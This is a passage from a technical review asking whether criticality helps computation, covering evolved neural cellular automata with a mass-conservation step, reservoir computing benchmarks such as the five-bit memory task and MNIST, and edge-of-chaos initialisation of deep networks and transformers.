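If the raw numbers for five cells in a longer row are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with zeros on both sides, the middle cell keeps e/(e + 2) = 0.58 and gives 0.21 to each neighbour. The numbers become 0, 0.21, 0.58, 0.21, 0, which still add up to 1. After the threshold the row is 0 1 1 1 0, whereas without the donation step it would be 0 0 1 0 0.

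The step, which Zhang and colleagues call mass conservation, therefore conserves the sum of the raw numbers within one update, before the threshold, but not the number of 1s. At the next update the network computes new raw numbers from the binary states, and their sum need not match the previous one, so no quantity persists in the automaton the way grains do in a sandpile. In the method of Papadopoulos and Guichard, the mass itself passes from one update to the next. For automata with whole-number states, they use a separate version that moves whole units.

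The step also widens the visible channel's neighbourhood from three cells to seven. How much cell j donates to cell i depends on the raw numbers of all of j's neighbours, so the amount i collects depends on raw numbers up to two cells away, which in turn depend on states up to three cells away. A fair test of conservation would include a baseline with the same neighbourhood size that does not preserve the sum.

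### Three runs against three

Zhang and colleagues evolved three automata with the step and three without. Each run lasted 500 generations and again used 96 candidates, 1,000 cells and 1,000 time steps. They replaced avalanche area with inter-arrival time, the gap between the starts of successive avalanches, so the set of six distributions differs slightly from the one used in 2025.

| Random seed | Baseline fitness | Baseline tests passed | Conserving fitness | Conserving tests passed |
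|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3.88 | 3 of 6 | 4.13 | 3 of 6 |
| 43 | 3.74 | 3 of 6 | 4.13 | 6 of 6 |
| 44 | 3.83 | 5 of 6 | 4.04 | 6 of 6 |

Average fitness was 4.10 with the conserving step and 3.82 without it, and every conserving run scored higher than every baseline run. If the step made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance one time in 20. Two conserving runs passed all six tests, and no baseline run did. Both successes would be conserving runs by chance one time in five. The evidence that the step raises fitness is therefore reasonable for such a small experiment, but the evidence that it produces more complete sets of power laws is weak.

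The pass counts are also unstable. Baseline run 44 passed two tests at its best-fitness checkpoint and five in the evaluation after training. In conserving run 44, the duration of clusters of 1s passed with a fitted exponent of 10.3. With that exponent, a cluster that lasts twice as long is about 1,260 times rarer, so nearly all last only a few steps, leaving hardly any range in which to see a power law. Zhang and colleagues call this pass trivial. Without it, the conserving run has five passes, the same as the baseline run with the same seed.

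Of the 36 p-values in the evaluation after training, 25 are 1.0, ten are 0.0, and one is 0.36. Data from real power laws should give p-values spread across the whole range, so the doubts about the 2025 test also apply here.

Fitness is a poor guide to which rules pass. Conserving runs 42 and 43 have almost the same fitness, but run 43 passed all six tests, while run 42 passed the three for 1s and failed the three for 0s. The 0.9 weighting allows lopsided rules like run 42's. The rule selected in 2025 passed all six tests with a fitness of only 2.97, though with slightly different distributions.

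Zhang and colleagues also report that evolution was 1.27 times faster with the step, averaging 37 hours instead of 47. Every run lasted 500 generations, so the speedup came from less time per generation.

### Evidence from rules selected to pass

Passing a goodness-of-fit test is less informative here than usual because evolution rewarded power-law avalanches across tens of thousands of candidates. In the 2025 study, the researchers kept running it until one rule passed every test. In the 2026 study, the code resets its random numbers before each evaluation, so every candidate faced the same random starting row, and part of a rule's score could depend on that row. The results show that small deterministic networks can produce avalanche statistics close to power laws in one channel, and that an evolution strategy can find such networks. They are much weaker evidence that those networks are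 at a phase transition.

Patterns at many scales can arise without any transition, as Wolfram Science's *Self-organized criticality* points out for simple additive automata, whose nested patterns need no tuning. When rule 90 starts from a single 1, for instance, it produces blank triangles of many sizes, with three times as many each time the width halves. An evolutionary search that rewards a wide range of cluster sizes could settle on a mechanism like this as easily as on a critical one.

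The relation between avalanche exponents described earlier would have been one independent check, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the average size at each duration, which it requires. In conserving run 44, the exponents for clusters of 0s are all about 1.5 to 1.6, so at a critical point average size should grow roughly in proportion to duration.

A better check is to vary a parameter and see whether the power law appears only at a particular value. *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024) does this for a variant of the Game of Life. As the model's parameter varies between 0.8 and 0.9, the goodness-of-fit p-value peaks near two critical points, and a power law is a plausible fit only there. In an evolved NCA, a natural parameter to vary is the threshold above which the first channel's output becomes 1. Moving it away from 0 in small steps, on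 rings of several lengths, would show whether the selected rule lies at a boundary between two kinds of behaviour or inside a broad region where power-law fits pass.

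## Critical automata as fixed reservoirs for a trained readout

An evolved automaton may be useful whether or not it sits exactly at a phase transition. The most direct way to find out is to use it as a reservoir, with its rule fixed. Reservoir computing began with two kinds of recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another: Jaeger's echo state networks of 2001 and the liquid state machines that Maass and colleagues introduced a year later. In the usual notation,

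x(t) = f(W_in u(t) + W x(t − 1)), y(t) = W_out x(t),

where u is the input, x the state of the reservoir and y the output. The experimenter fixes W_in and W, often at random, and trains only W_out. Training is cheap because no error signal has to travel back through time. Almost anything that responds to input can be the reservoir. Glover, Osipov and Nichele (2024), in *On when is Reservoir Computing with Cellular Automata Beneficial?*, mention an experiment that recognised speech from the waves on a bucket of water. With an automaton, the rule takes the place of f and W.

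### What a linear readout cannot do alone

A linear readout cannot compute the XOR of two bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The readout outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To be correct on the inputs 10 and 01, it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To be correct on 00 and 11, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

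If an otherwise blank row contains bits a and b with one cell between them, one step of rule 90 sets the middle cell to a ⊕ b, and the readout only has to copy it. Rule 90 is chaotic and was not trained for this task, so a reservoir can be useful without being critical. The feature claim is that critical reservoirs are better than others.

### Memory against separation

In many tasks, data arrives over time. A linear readout has no memory, so the reservoir's current state must contain any past information needed for the answer. Different histories must therefore lead to different states, a property called separation. The influence of the initial state and of old inputs must also fade, or the same recent input would produce a different state each time. This property is called fading memory and is essentially the same as Jaeger's "echo state property".

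In *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, Legenstein and Maass (2005) describe separating inputs and forgetting the starting state as conflicting properties. A chaotic network separates inputs that differ only slightly, but it also amplifies differences left over from its starting state. A very ordered network forgets its starting state, but it separates inputs only weakly. The case for the edge of chaos is that a network near the boundary between order and chaos can have enough of both properties.

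Rule 90 can miss this balance badly. Suppose the experimenter adds each input to the row with ⊕. If two copies of the reservoir start in different states and receive the same inputs, the inputs cancel out of the difference between them, which still evolves by rule 90. On a ring of eight cells, every difference disappears within four steps, so the reservoir keeps no trace of earlier inputs. On a ring of nine, the effect of one flipped cell never disappears. Glover, Lind and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Rules and Parameters of Reservoir Computing with Elementary Cellular Automata* that rule 90's performance depended on the size of the grid.

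### Random networks near the transition

The early evidence for the feature claim came from neural networks rather than automata. Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-time computation at the edge of chaos in recurrent neural networks*, studied random networks of threshold units, which take one of two values depending on whether their total input reaches a threshold. Each unit receives input from K others and from a stream of random bits shared by all units.

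A flipped unit feeds K others on average. If each of those flips with probability p, the damage grows when Kp is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. With K = 5, the transition between order and chaos is at p = 0.2. The researchers could move a network from order to chaos by changing the variance of the connection weights, which changes p.

In *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein extended the model and measured the trade-off between memory and separation with a single number. They calculated how far apart two copies of a network end up when 10% of their input bits differ, then subtracted the distance that remains when only the starting states differ and the distance caused by the latest input alone. The result is small both in ordered networks, which barely respond to past differences in input, and in chaotic networks, where different starting states alone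 push the copies far apart. It peaked very close to the transition between order and chaos.

Performance also peaked there. One task was delayed three-bit parity, in which the readout must determine whether an odd number of 1s occurred in three consecutive input bits some steps earlier. The task requires memory, and no linear readout of the input bits can solve it. Another test averaged the scores on 50 random functions of the last five bits.

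The researchers also had each unit estimate its own p, then scale its incoming weights down slightly if the estimate was above 1/K and up if it was below. Networks that started deep in the chaotic or the ordered regime moved to the transition, and their parity scores rose to the level of networks tuned in advance.

This is the strongest evidence for the feature claim because the researchers varied a parameter across the transition while keeping the readout type and tasks fixed. However, all the tasks required both memory and nonlinear processing, so we can't tell from the results whether easier tasks also benefit.

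### Tasks that do better away from the edge

Legenstein and Maass tested a more realistic model of 540 spiking neurons at 90 combinations of connection range and strength. A linear readout had to recognise noisy versions of fixed spike patterns. The line where the Lyapunov exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance, but they considered it an unsatisfactory predictor because a line can't mark out the whole region of good settings and doesn't show why a setting is good. The best region also moved when the task changed from recognising spike patterns to computing with firing rates.

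One proposal is to measure separately how well a reservoir distinguishes different inputs and how little noise changes its states. The first test runs the reservoir on m clearly different inputs and puts the resulting states side by side as the columns of a matrix. If the matrix has rank m, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, a linear readout can give the m inputs any outputs. The second test does the same with many noisy versions of a few inputs. Here a low rank is better, because a readout that can treat every noisy version differently will learn the noise.

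Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, gives two counterexamples to the rule that the edge of chaos is always best for reservoir computing. Both use 100 nodes with cubic polynomial dynamics. At the boundary, the node values grow without bound instead of becoming chaotic, so Carroll calls it the edge of stability.

One reservoir received the x variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, and the readout had to reproduce the z variable. With some settings, the error was smallest just before the reservoir became unstable, but with others it was smallest well away from that point and grew as the reservoir approached it. In the second case, the reservoir's own dynamics had started to interfere with its response to the Lorenz system, so its state was no longer a reliable function of that system's state.

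In the other counterexample, memory was a disadvantage because the reservoir responded more slowly as it approached instability and could not keep up with a rapidly changing target. The same reservoir worked best at the edge when Carroll gave it the slower Lorenz signal. The entropy of the reservoir's activity was highest near the edge in all these cases, so a reservoir with more varied activity was not always more accurate.

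Carroll searched random settings for examples of both kinds, so the results disprove a universal rule but don't show how often it fails. Carroll's earlier *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019) reached a similar conclusion, which the tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) accepts.

In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the pattern to task difficulty. Their reservoir was a chip with 32 electronic neurons, each with 32 connections. The researchers chose how many connections carried outside input and how many came from other neurons. With little outside input, the connections between neurons grew strong and the network came close to criticality. Its avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, and each spike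 triggered nearly one more on average.

The researchers then used a linear readout of 16 neurons to calculate either the sum or the parity of the last n input bits. The best network for summing five bits was well away from criticality, while the best for summing 25 bits was close to it. Parity is harder for a linear readout, and its best setting was nearer to criticality than the sum's. When the researchers switched a network between a near-critical and a clearly subcritical setting, it did better at 15-bit parity in the near-critical setting and at five-bit parity in the subcritical one.

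Information about the input remained in single neurons for roughly 60 milliseconds near criticality and 20 milliseconds far from it. A long memory helps when the answer depends on old input, but otherwise it mixes irrelevant old input with the new. Thirty-two neurons are too few for a sharp transition, but in simulations of larger networks the avalanche cutoff grew with network size, as theory predicts.

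### The five-bit memory test

In *Reservoir Computing using Cellular Automata* (2014), Yilmaz replaced the recurrent network with a cellular automaton. The input went into randomly chosen cells, and the readout received every row the rule then produced. Yilmaz reported that this takes orders of magnitude less computation than an echo state network. *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* (2018) calls the idea that automata compute best at the edge of chaos a heuristic conjecture. It also describes a design that divides the work between two rules of different classes, so that the reservoir can be sensitive to current input and still forget old input. In this design, no single rule has to be critical.

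The standard test for automaton reservoirs is the five-bit memory task. In the version that Pontes-Filho and colleagues gave their critical NCA, the reservoir receives five bits one at a time, then 200 steps with no new information, the last of which is the cue for the readout to reproduce the five bits in order. The automaton had 80 cells and ran three updates per task step, or 630 updates in all. The readout recalled every bit correctly in all 100 runs, each of which fed the input into different cells.

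A perfect score after 200 steps is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible messages. Researchers usually train the readout on all 32 and then score it on the same 32. Pontes-Filho and colleagues also tested on all 32, so the test included every message their readout had seen in training.

Glover and colleagues (2023) solved the task with random vectors, and Legenstein and Maass's rank condition explains how. At any one recall step, the readout has to label 32 states, one for each message. The NCA's row holds 80 × 5 = 400 binary values, and 32 random rows of that length are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some linear readout can produce any given set of labels. A chaotic rule acts much like a random generator, except that it turns a given message into the same disordered row every time, so the readout can memorise the rows. The full task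 requires more dimensions because one readout must handle all five recall steps and the waiting period, but extra cells or recorded rows can supply them.

The test does not reward fading memory, since the messages contain no noise and the readout is never tested on a message outside its training set. Glover and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the test in its present form. Their 2024 paper cites a stricter version by Margem and Gedik, who trained on only two or three of the 32 messages. Some rules with more ordered behaviour could still solve this version.

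Class IV rules, the elementary rules usually associated with the edge of chaos, also did not stand out in a newer comparison. Yokota (2026), in *Elementary Cellular Automata for Reservoir Computing with Modest Resources*, ran the five-bit test with the same 200-step delay and a separate readout for each number of updates between inputs. The additive class III rules 60, 90, 150 and 165 did well when that number was a power of 2. After that many updates, each cell of rule 90 depends on only two of the starting cells, so a disturbance stays small. The class IV rules 54 and 110 and the chaotic rule 22 did well only when the readout also received the rows in between.

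Even rules that only shift the row succeeded at some settings. The shifted message returns after going around the ring, and the constant input during the delay does little damage to it. The successful settings changed with the size of the ring, so the score reflects the ring more than the rule.

Yokota also used a task without this weakness. The readout had to predict a sequence in which each number depends on up to ten previous numbers and on the product of two inputs, and Yokota tested it on data not used in training. The largest improvement over earlier automaton reservoirs came from a class II rule. This fits Cramer and colleagues' finding, because the task needs only a short memory.

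### Recognising digits

Handwritten digits offer a test with new examples. Pontes-Filho and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of 28 × 28 pixels. They turned every pixel black or white, laid the 784 pixels out in a row as the first channel of the NCA, and ran four time steps. A linear readout learned from 60,000 images and classified another 10,000. They trained it ten times for each reservoir:

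| Reservoir | Best accuracy in ten runs | Inputs to the readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.18% | 784 |
| Rule 94 | 93.73% | 3,136 |
| Rule 30 | 94.00% | 3,136 |
| Critical NCA | 94.24% | 15,680 |

On average, the chaotic rule 30 scored 93.91% and the critical NCA 93.78%, reversing the order at the top. The NCA's results also varied the most. Neither the images nor the deterministic automaton changed between runs, so the variation presumably came from training the readout. Comparing the best of ten runs favours the reservoir whose results vary most.

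The NCA removed about 30% of the errors that the readout made without a reservoir, but this doesn't show that criticality was the reason. The NCA's readout had five times as many inputs as the readout for rule 30, and still did no better on average. When the researchers used only the first channel, which evolution had selected for its avalanches, performance was considerably worse than with all five. They did not test a non-critical NCA of the same size, such as one with random weights, so the other channels might have helped only by providing more features.

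The digit task is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of criticality. After four steps, a cell depends on pixels at most four places to either side, so the relations between distant cells that define a critical system have no time to form. The readout's input is short stretches of a pixel row transformed by the rule, and many rules transform them well.

In a 2024 paper, Glover and colleagues ran the elementary rules for three steps on black-and-white MNIST images, and most of them reduced the error significantly. Rule 94, a class II rule, did best, cutting the error from 8.2% to 4.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the images were split differently. The benefit also depended on the readout. Rule 126 helped a linear classifier a great deal but added nothing to a network with four trained layers, which reached 97.36% accuracy without the automaton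 and 97.31% with it.

The same paper reports a failure that shows why such controls matter. Glover and colleagues applied automata to a large archive of time-series classification tasks, using an encoding that gives similar numbers similar bit strings. The complete system did well, but the average result improved when they removed the automaton. The good results came from the encoding alone, and no elementary rule improved the overall score.

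### The 2026 comparison and the choice of checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues compared evolved NCAs with and without a mass-conservation step on three tasks. The comparison bears on the feature claim because the conserving automata scored higher on the fitness measure for criticality. On the five-bit task, all six automata scored perfectly, including those that passed only three of the six tests for power laws. On MNIST, the conserving automata averaged 93.54% and the baseline automata, which lacked the conservation step, averaged 93.81%, compared with 91.12% with no reservoir. The baseline automata scored slightly higher in all three pairs of runs.

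The third task was Cart-Pole, in which a controller moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500, and random moves score about 20. The automaton ran for 100 updates before each decision, and a linear readout learned to estimate the future reward of each move. After 1,000 practice attempts, the conserving automata averaged 120.6 over 100 more attempts, compared with 88.6 for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues took this as tentative support for a link between criticality and computation.

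That lead depends on which baseline automata they used. For two of the three baseline runs, the average of 88.6 leaves out the automaton from the last generation. It uses the saved generation, or checkpoint, whose avalanches had passed the most power-law tests. Zhang and colleagues also reported what the last generation had scored:

| Random seed | Baseline, re-selected for criticality | Baseline, last generation | Conserving |
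|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100.7 (not re-selected) | 100.7 | 57.7 |
| 43 | 87.8 | 159.2 | 140.7 |
| 44 | 77.3 | 146.7 | 163.4 |
| Average | 88.6 | 135.5 | 120.6 |

With the last generation, the baseline averages (100.7 + 159.2 + 146.7)/3 = 135.5, and the conserving automata's 32-point lead becomes a 15-point deficit. Neither gap is reliable, since the conserving scores alone range from 57.7 to 163.4, but the reported advantage came from the re-selection.

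In both runs with re-selection, the generation with the better avalanche statistics scored about 70 points lower than the last generation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mass conservation makes criticality compatible with good performance, because the conserving automata did not need re-selection. But the scores may simply be very noisy. The two baseline automata with seed 44 came from generations 492 and 499, yet one scored nearly twice as much as the other.

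Zhang and colleagues also point out that the highest Cart-Pole score in their main comparison, 163.4, came from a conserving automaton that passed all six power-law tests. Another conserving run passed all six and scored 140.7, while the third passed only three tests and had the lowest score. With three runs, the least critical one would score lowest by chance one time in three.

### What the reservoir evidence supports

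Reservoirs close to the critical transition have an advantage only on some tasks. In random threshold networks and on the neuromorphic chip, they did better on tasks that combined long memory with nonlinear processing, while reservoirs further away did better on easier tasks. Carroll's results show that a reservoir near the edge can also be a poor match for a task. The distance from the transition is therefore a setting to tune for each task.

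It remains unproven that criticality makes cellular automata better reservoirs. Critical NCAs make usable reservoirs, but so do ordered and chaotic rules with far fewer inputs to the readout, and no published comparison isolates the effect of criticality. A better experiment would evolve five-channel NCAs to several distances from a measured transition, give each the same readout, and test them on messages not used in training, with delays of varying length. If criticality helps automata as it helped the threshold networks, the near-critical NCAs should gain an advantage as the delay grows.

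## Starting deep networks at the boundary between order and chaos

Unlike a reservoir, a learner that starts out critical can leave that state as soon as its weights change. The best-developed theory of critical initialization concerns ordinary deep networks, where depth corresponds to time. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below it, much as an automaton's rule turns one row into the next. Two slightly different inputs either converge as they pass through the layers (order) or move apart (chaos).

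### Two inputs in a random network

Take a network with N units per layer. Unit i of layer l + 1 computes the total

h_i(l + 1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j(l)) + b_i,

where φ is the activation, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total. Before training, the weights W_ij are random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and the constants b_i, called biases, are random with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what such a network does to its inputs when the layers are very wide.

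The totals in a wide layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Their variance q measures the size of the signal, and it changes from layer to layer as

q(l + 1) = σ_w² · E[φ(√q(l) z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes an average over it. If φ is tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

Now feed in a second input that is almost the same as the first, and let δ_j be the difference between the two totals at unit j. Its two outputs differ by φ′(h_j) δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The biases cancel, so the difference at unit i of the next layer is Σ_j W_ij φ′(h_j) δ_j. Because the weights are independent with mean 0, the cross terms vanish on average when this sum is squared, leaving (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ′(h_j)² δ_j². In a wide layer, the size of a small random difference at a unit is unrelated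 to that unit's total, so each layer multiplies the average squared difference by

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* z)²].

The formula averages the squared slope of the activation over the totals that units typically receive. The network is ordered if χ is below 1, chaotic if it is above 1, and at the edge of chaos if it equals 1. The condition was similar for the random threshold networks in the reservoir experiments, where flipping one unit should flip one other on average.

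The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else. With σ_w = 1 and no bias variance, q* = 0, so every total ends up near zero and χ = 1. Bias variance keeps the totals away from zero, which lowers the slope, so the weights must be larger to keep χ at 1. The critical settings for tanh therefore form a line. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives σ_w² = 1.95 with σ_b² = 0.09 as another point on it.

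ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, has a slope of 1 for half of the totals and 0 for the rest. The average squared slope is 1/2 whatever the size of the signal, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the critical weight variance is 2. The signal then keeps its size only if the bias variance is 0, since any other value adds to q at every layer. ReLU has a single critical point, known as He initialisation after Kaiming He. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) gives the critical variance as 2/μ₂ when random noise multiplies the units' outputs, where μ₂ is the mean square of the noise.

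### Fifty layers

Passing through l layers multiplies a small squared difference by χ^l = e^(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ is the depth scale. Below the transition, ξ is the number of layers over which the squared difference falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its original size.

| χ | Depth scale ξ (layers) | Squared difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.5% of its original size |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 61% |
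| 1 | Infinite | 100% |
| 1.01 | Negative (growth) | 1.6 times |
| 1.1 | Negative (growth) | 117 times |

The growth in the last rows cannot continue indefinitely because tanh limits the outputs. In the chaotic regime, two inputs approach a fixed correlation below 1, however similar they were at first. Poole and colleagues found that this takes about 20 layers. The representations of all pairs of inputs are then equally different, so the top layers no longer preserve which inputs were similar. An ordered network also loses this information, because its representations of all inputs become the same.

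A network at χ = 1 loses this information too, but more slowly. For smooth activations, Caesar gives 1 minus the correlation between two inputs after l layers as ε₀/(1 + κε₀l), where ε₀ is its initial value and κ grows with the size of the signal. With κ = 0.1, pairs that start at 0.5 and 0.1 reach 0.14 and 0.07 after 50 layers, so the first pair goes from five times as far apart as the second to about twice as far apart.

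Gradients behave in the same way. Training starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how it depends on each unit. If g_j is that dependence at unit j of layer l, then

g_j(l) = φ′(h_j) Σ_i W_ij g_i(l + 1).

Gradients pass down through the same weights and slopes that carried the differences upwards, so each layer also multiplies the average squared gradient by χ. With χ = 0.9, the squared gradient at the bottom of a 50-layer stack is 0.5% of its value at the top, and the lower layers hardly learn. With χ = 1.1, it is 117 times its value at the top, and a learning rate that suits the top layers is far too high for the lower ones.

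In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues derived this by treating the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which isn't strictly true. They checked the result on untrained networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, using MNIST digits. The gradient shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, close to the prediction.

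### Which networks train

Poole and colleagues had studied how complicated a function a random network can compute. When they passed a circle of inputs through a chaotic network, the total curvature of the circle's image grew exponentially with depth, so chaos looked like an advantage by that measure. To test whether gradient descent could train such networks, Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ_w² between 1 and 4, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

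The networks trained successfully if their depth was at most about six times the depth scale over which correlations between inputs settle. For an ordered network with χ = 0.9, that allows about 57 layers. The same limit held for both data sets, two optimisation methods and different training lengths. The factor of six is an observation that the paper does not explain.

Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, provided a sharper test of whether stable gradients are enough to train very deep networks. Two copies of the same input with different units silenced no longer match at any setting, so the critical point disappears, but the size of the gradients can still stay stable. Silencing even 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the depth scale for correlations predicted this limit. Training therefore depends on preserving the relations between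 inputs as well as the size of the gradients.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) argues that researchers never define "signal propagation" and in practice mean only that correlations between inputs stay roughly the same from layer to layer. The criticism is fair, since a network can bring two inputs very close together and still keep them distinct. It doesn't undermine the dropout result, because correlations can predict trainability without measuring information.

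### Being critical on paper

The formula for χ assumes infinitely wide layers. In a narrow network, the growth factor varies randomly from layer to layer, and the typical outcome differs from the average. Caesar gives the example of layers that each multiply a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average growth factor is 1, but in most networks the quantity falls by 1% every two layers. The average stays at 1 because the quantity grows a lot in a few networks, but anyone training a single network will probably get a typical one.

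By Caesar's formula, the typical squared difference in a ReLU network N units wide is multiplied by e^(−2.5/N) at each layer when the network starts at its critical point. After 96 layers, 2.4% of it remains in a network 64 units wide and 79% in one 1,024 units wide. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) similarly proves that the Lyapunov exponent under He initialisation is clearly negative in narrow networks and close to zero in wide ones.

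Caesar then trained networks 64 units wide for two passes through MNIST, averaging test accuracy over 100 networks for each setting:

| Starting weights | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1, no bias variance | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, chosen point on the infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, same method, corrected for width | 95.2% | 90.3% |
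| ReLU, σ_w² = 2, no bias variance | 91.0% | 49.1% |

A deep, narrow network needs more than a critical start. The first and last rows use the textbook critical settings, and both did badly at 96 layers. The two better rows use the point on the critical line where the signal is as large as it can be without making inputs too alike, and they scale the first layer so that the signal starts at that size. These choices account for most of the gain. The correction for width raised accuracy by one percentage point at 96 layers, which is within the error.

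### Trainability and inductive bias

Trainability is whether optimisation makes progress on the training data, and is separate from the learner's inductive bias. Schoenholz and colleagues measured trainability and said they were not trying to optimise test accuracy.

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a network's trainability and its ability to generalize can differ. They used the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network, this table stays constant during training, so it determines what the network predicts after training.

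In a deep ordered network, all entries of the table become nearly equal. A training step on any image then changes the outputs for all images by nearly the same amount, so the network learns the differences between images extremely slowly. In a deep chaotic network, the entries for pairs of different images become negligible compared with the entries that pair an image with itself. The network can memorise each training image, but what it learns has no effect on new images. At the edge of chaos, the network stays trainable at any depth, and the influence of the training images on new ones fades only in proportion to 1/depth.

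Xiao and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Far into the chaotic regime, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but about 10% on new ones, which is the rate for guessing. In the earlier experiments, deep chaotic networks failed to train. The learning rate probably explains the difference, because Xiao and colleagues set it separately for each network according to the theory, under which the rate must shrink exponentially as chaotic networks get deeper.

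*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) found that networks with random weights are strongly biased toward computing simple functions. This inductive bias weakened as larger weights and more layers took the networks further into chaos. The result is a reason to avoid chaos when a task has a simple solution, but it does not favor the critical point over the ordered side.

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, proved that, for activations such as tanh and sine, the neural tangent kernel at the critical point becomes proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs as depth increases. The network therefore learns patterns fastest when they follow similarities present in its outputs before training. If one pattern has ten times the kernel eigenvalue of another, each training step removes ten times as large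 a fraction of its error. With a learning rate that halves the first pattern's error at every step, halving the second's takes about 14 steps.

The critical initialization determines this inductive bias, which helps if inputs that are similar under the kernel also have similar correct answers. The proof also takes the width to infinity before the depth. In that limit the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas the kernels of practical networks often change as they learn.

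The theory thus strongly supports the claim that a critical start helps deep networks train when they lack modern stabilisers. It gives little reason to expect a critical start to lead to better solutions than other starts that also train well. This distinction also matters when researchers compare kinds of pre-training, because rescaling the starting weights can remove an advantage that seemed to come from the data. Stern and colleagues found this with automaton data for language models.

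### Skip connections and normalisation

Most current networks have skip (or residual) connections, which add each block's input to its output. If the block has fresh random weights, the cross terms again average out, and the squared difference grows by the factor 1 + χ, where χ describes the block alone. The signal can therefore no longer vanish, but it can explode. Even a strongly ordered block with χ = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.1, or 117-fold growth over 50 layers. Multiplying each block's output by a number a changes the factor to 1 + a²χ. With a² = 1/L in a network of L layers, the total growth never exceeds e^χ, which is about 2.7 when χ = 1.

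Normalisation layers rescale activity to a standard size, which limits this growth. They do not by themselves keep inputs apart, because two signals of standard size can still point in nearly the same direction. The ratio of the kernel's largest to its typical eigenvalues governs trainability. Xiao and colleagues found that skip connections did not change how this ratio evolves with depth, though they made the kernel's entries grow exponentially. They also found that layer normalisation could help with the exploding gradients. With these components, a designer can adjust more than the weight variance, and hitting χ = 1 exactly in each block matters less.

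### Transformers start on one side of the transition

In a transformer, the main quantity is the similarity between the tokens of a single text. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated the effect of this averaging at initialisation in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, using a parameter β that sets the scale of the weights behind the attention scores.

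For very long texts, they found a sharp transition at a critical value of β. Below it, each token attends almost equally to all the others, so they all receive the same average and their vectors become identical. This failure is called rank collapse. Above it, each token attends mainly to a few others that the random weights favour, which is called entropy collapse. At twice the critical β, each token effectively attends to only two tokens.

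Strong enough skip connections prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. A good start therefore has β below the transition and skip connections above a minimum strength that depends on depth. Giorlandino and Goldt tested this on 60-layer transformers trained on a collection of simple stories. Models started in the predicted region trained, while those started in either collapse regime did not. The best start for attention layers is therefore below the transition rather than at it. For the feed-forward layers between them, Giorlandino and Goldt recommend starting at the edge of chaos to allow unlimited depth, together with a modified attention that subtracts the average.

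Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, compared untrained transformers with trained ones. At each layer they measured how easily the token vectors reveal which document they came from, and along how many directions the vectors vary within a document. They made 156 untrained versions by randomizing the weights inside the blocks of trained models. Most of these drifted towards collapse with depth if the random weights were small, and towards noise if they were large. Eight trained models from five families entered a small central region, typically about a tenth of the way through the layers, and stayed there.

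Song and colleagues defined that region by where trained models end up, so finding trained models there isn't a separate result. It is more striking that models from four institutions, trained on different texts, ended up so close together. Some untrained networks also passed through the region but did not stay there. Training produces the stable behaviour, and a good initialization only has to allow this.

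### Training moves the network

Networks also leave the edge of chaos as they learn. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and found that ordinary gradient descent drove them steadily into the chaotic regime. They then added a local rule that strengthens a unit's incoming weights if its output varies too little between images and weakens them if it varies too much. On its own, the rule brought both ordered and chaotic networks to the critical point. Combined with gradient descent, it kept them near that point, but accuracy fell as the rule was made stronger.

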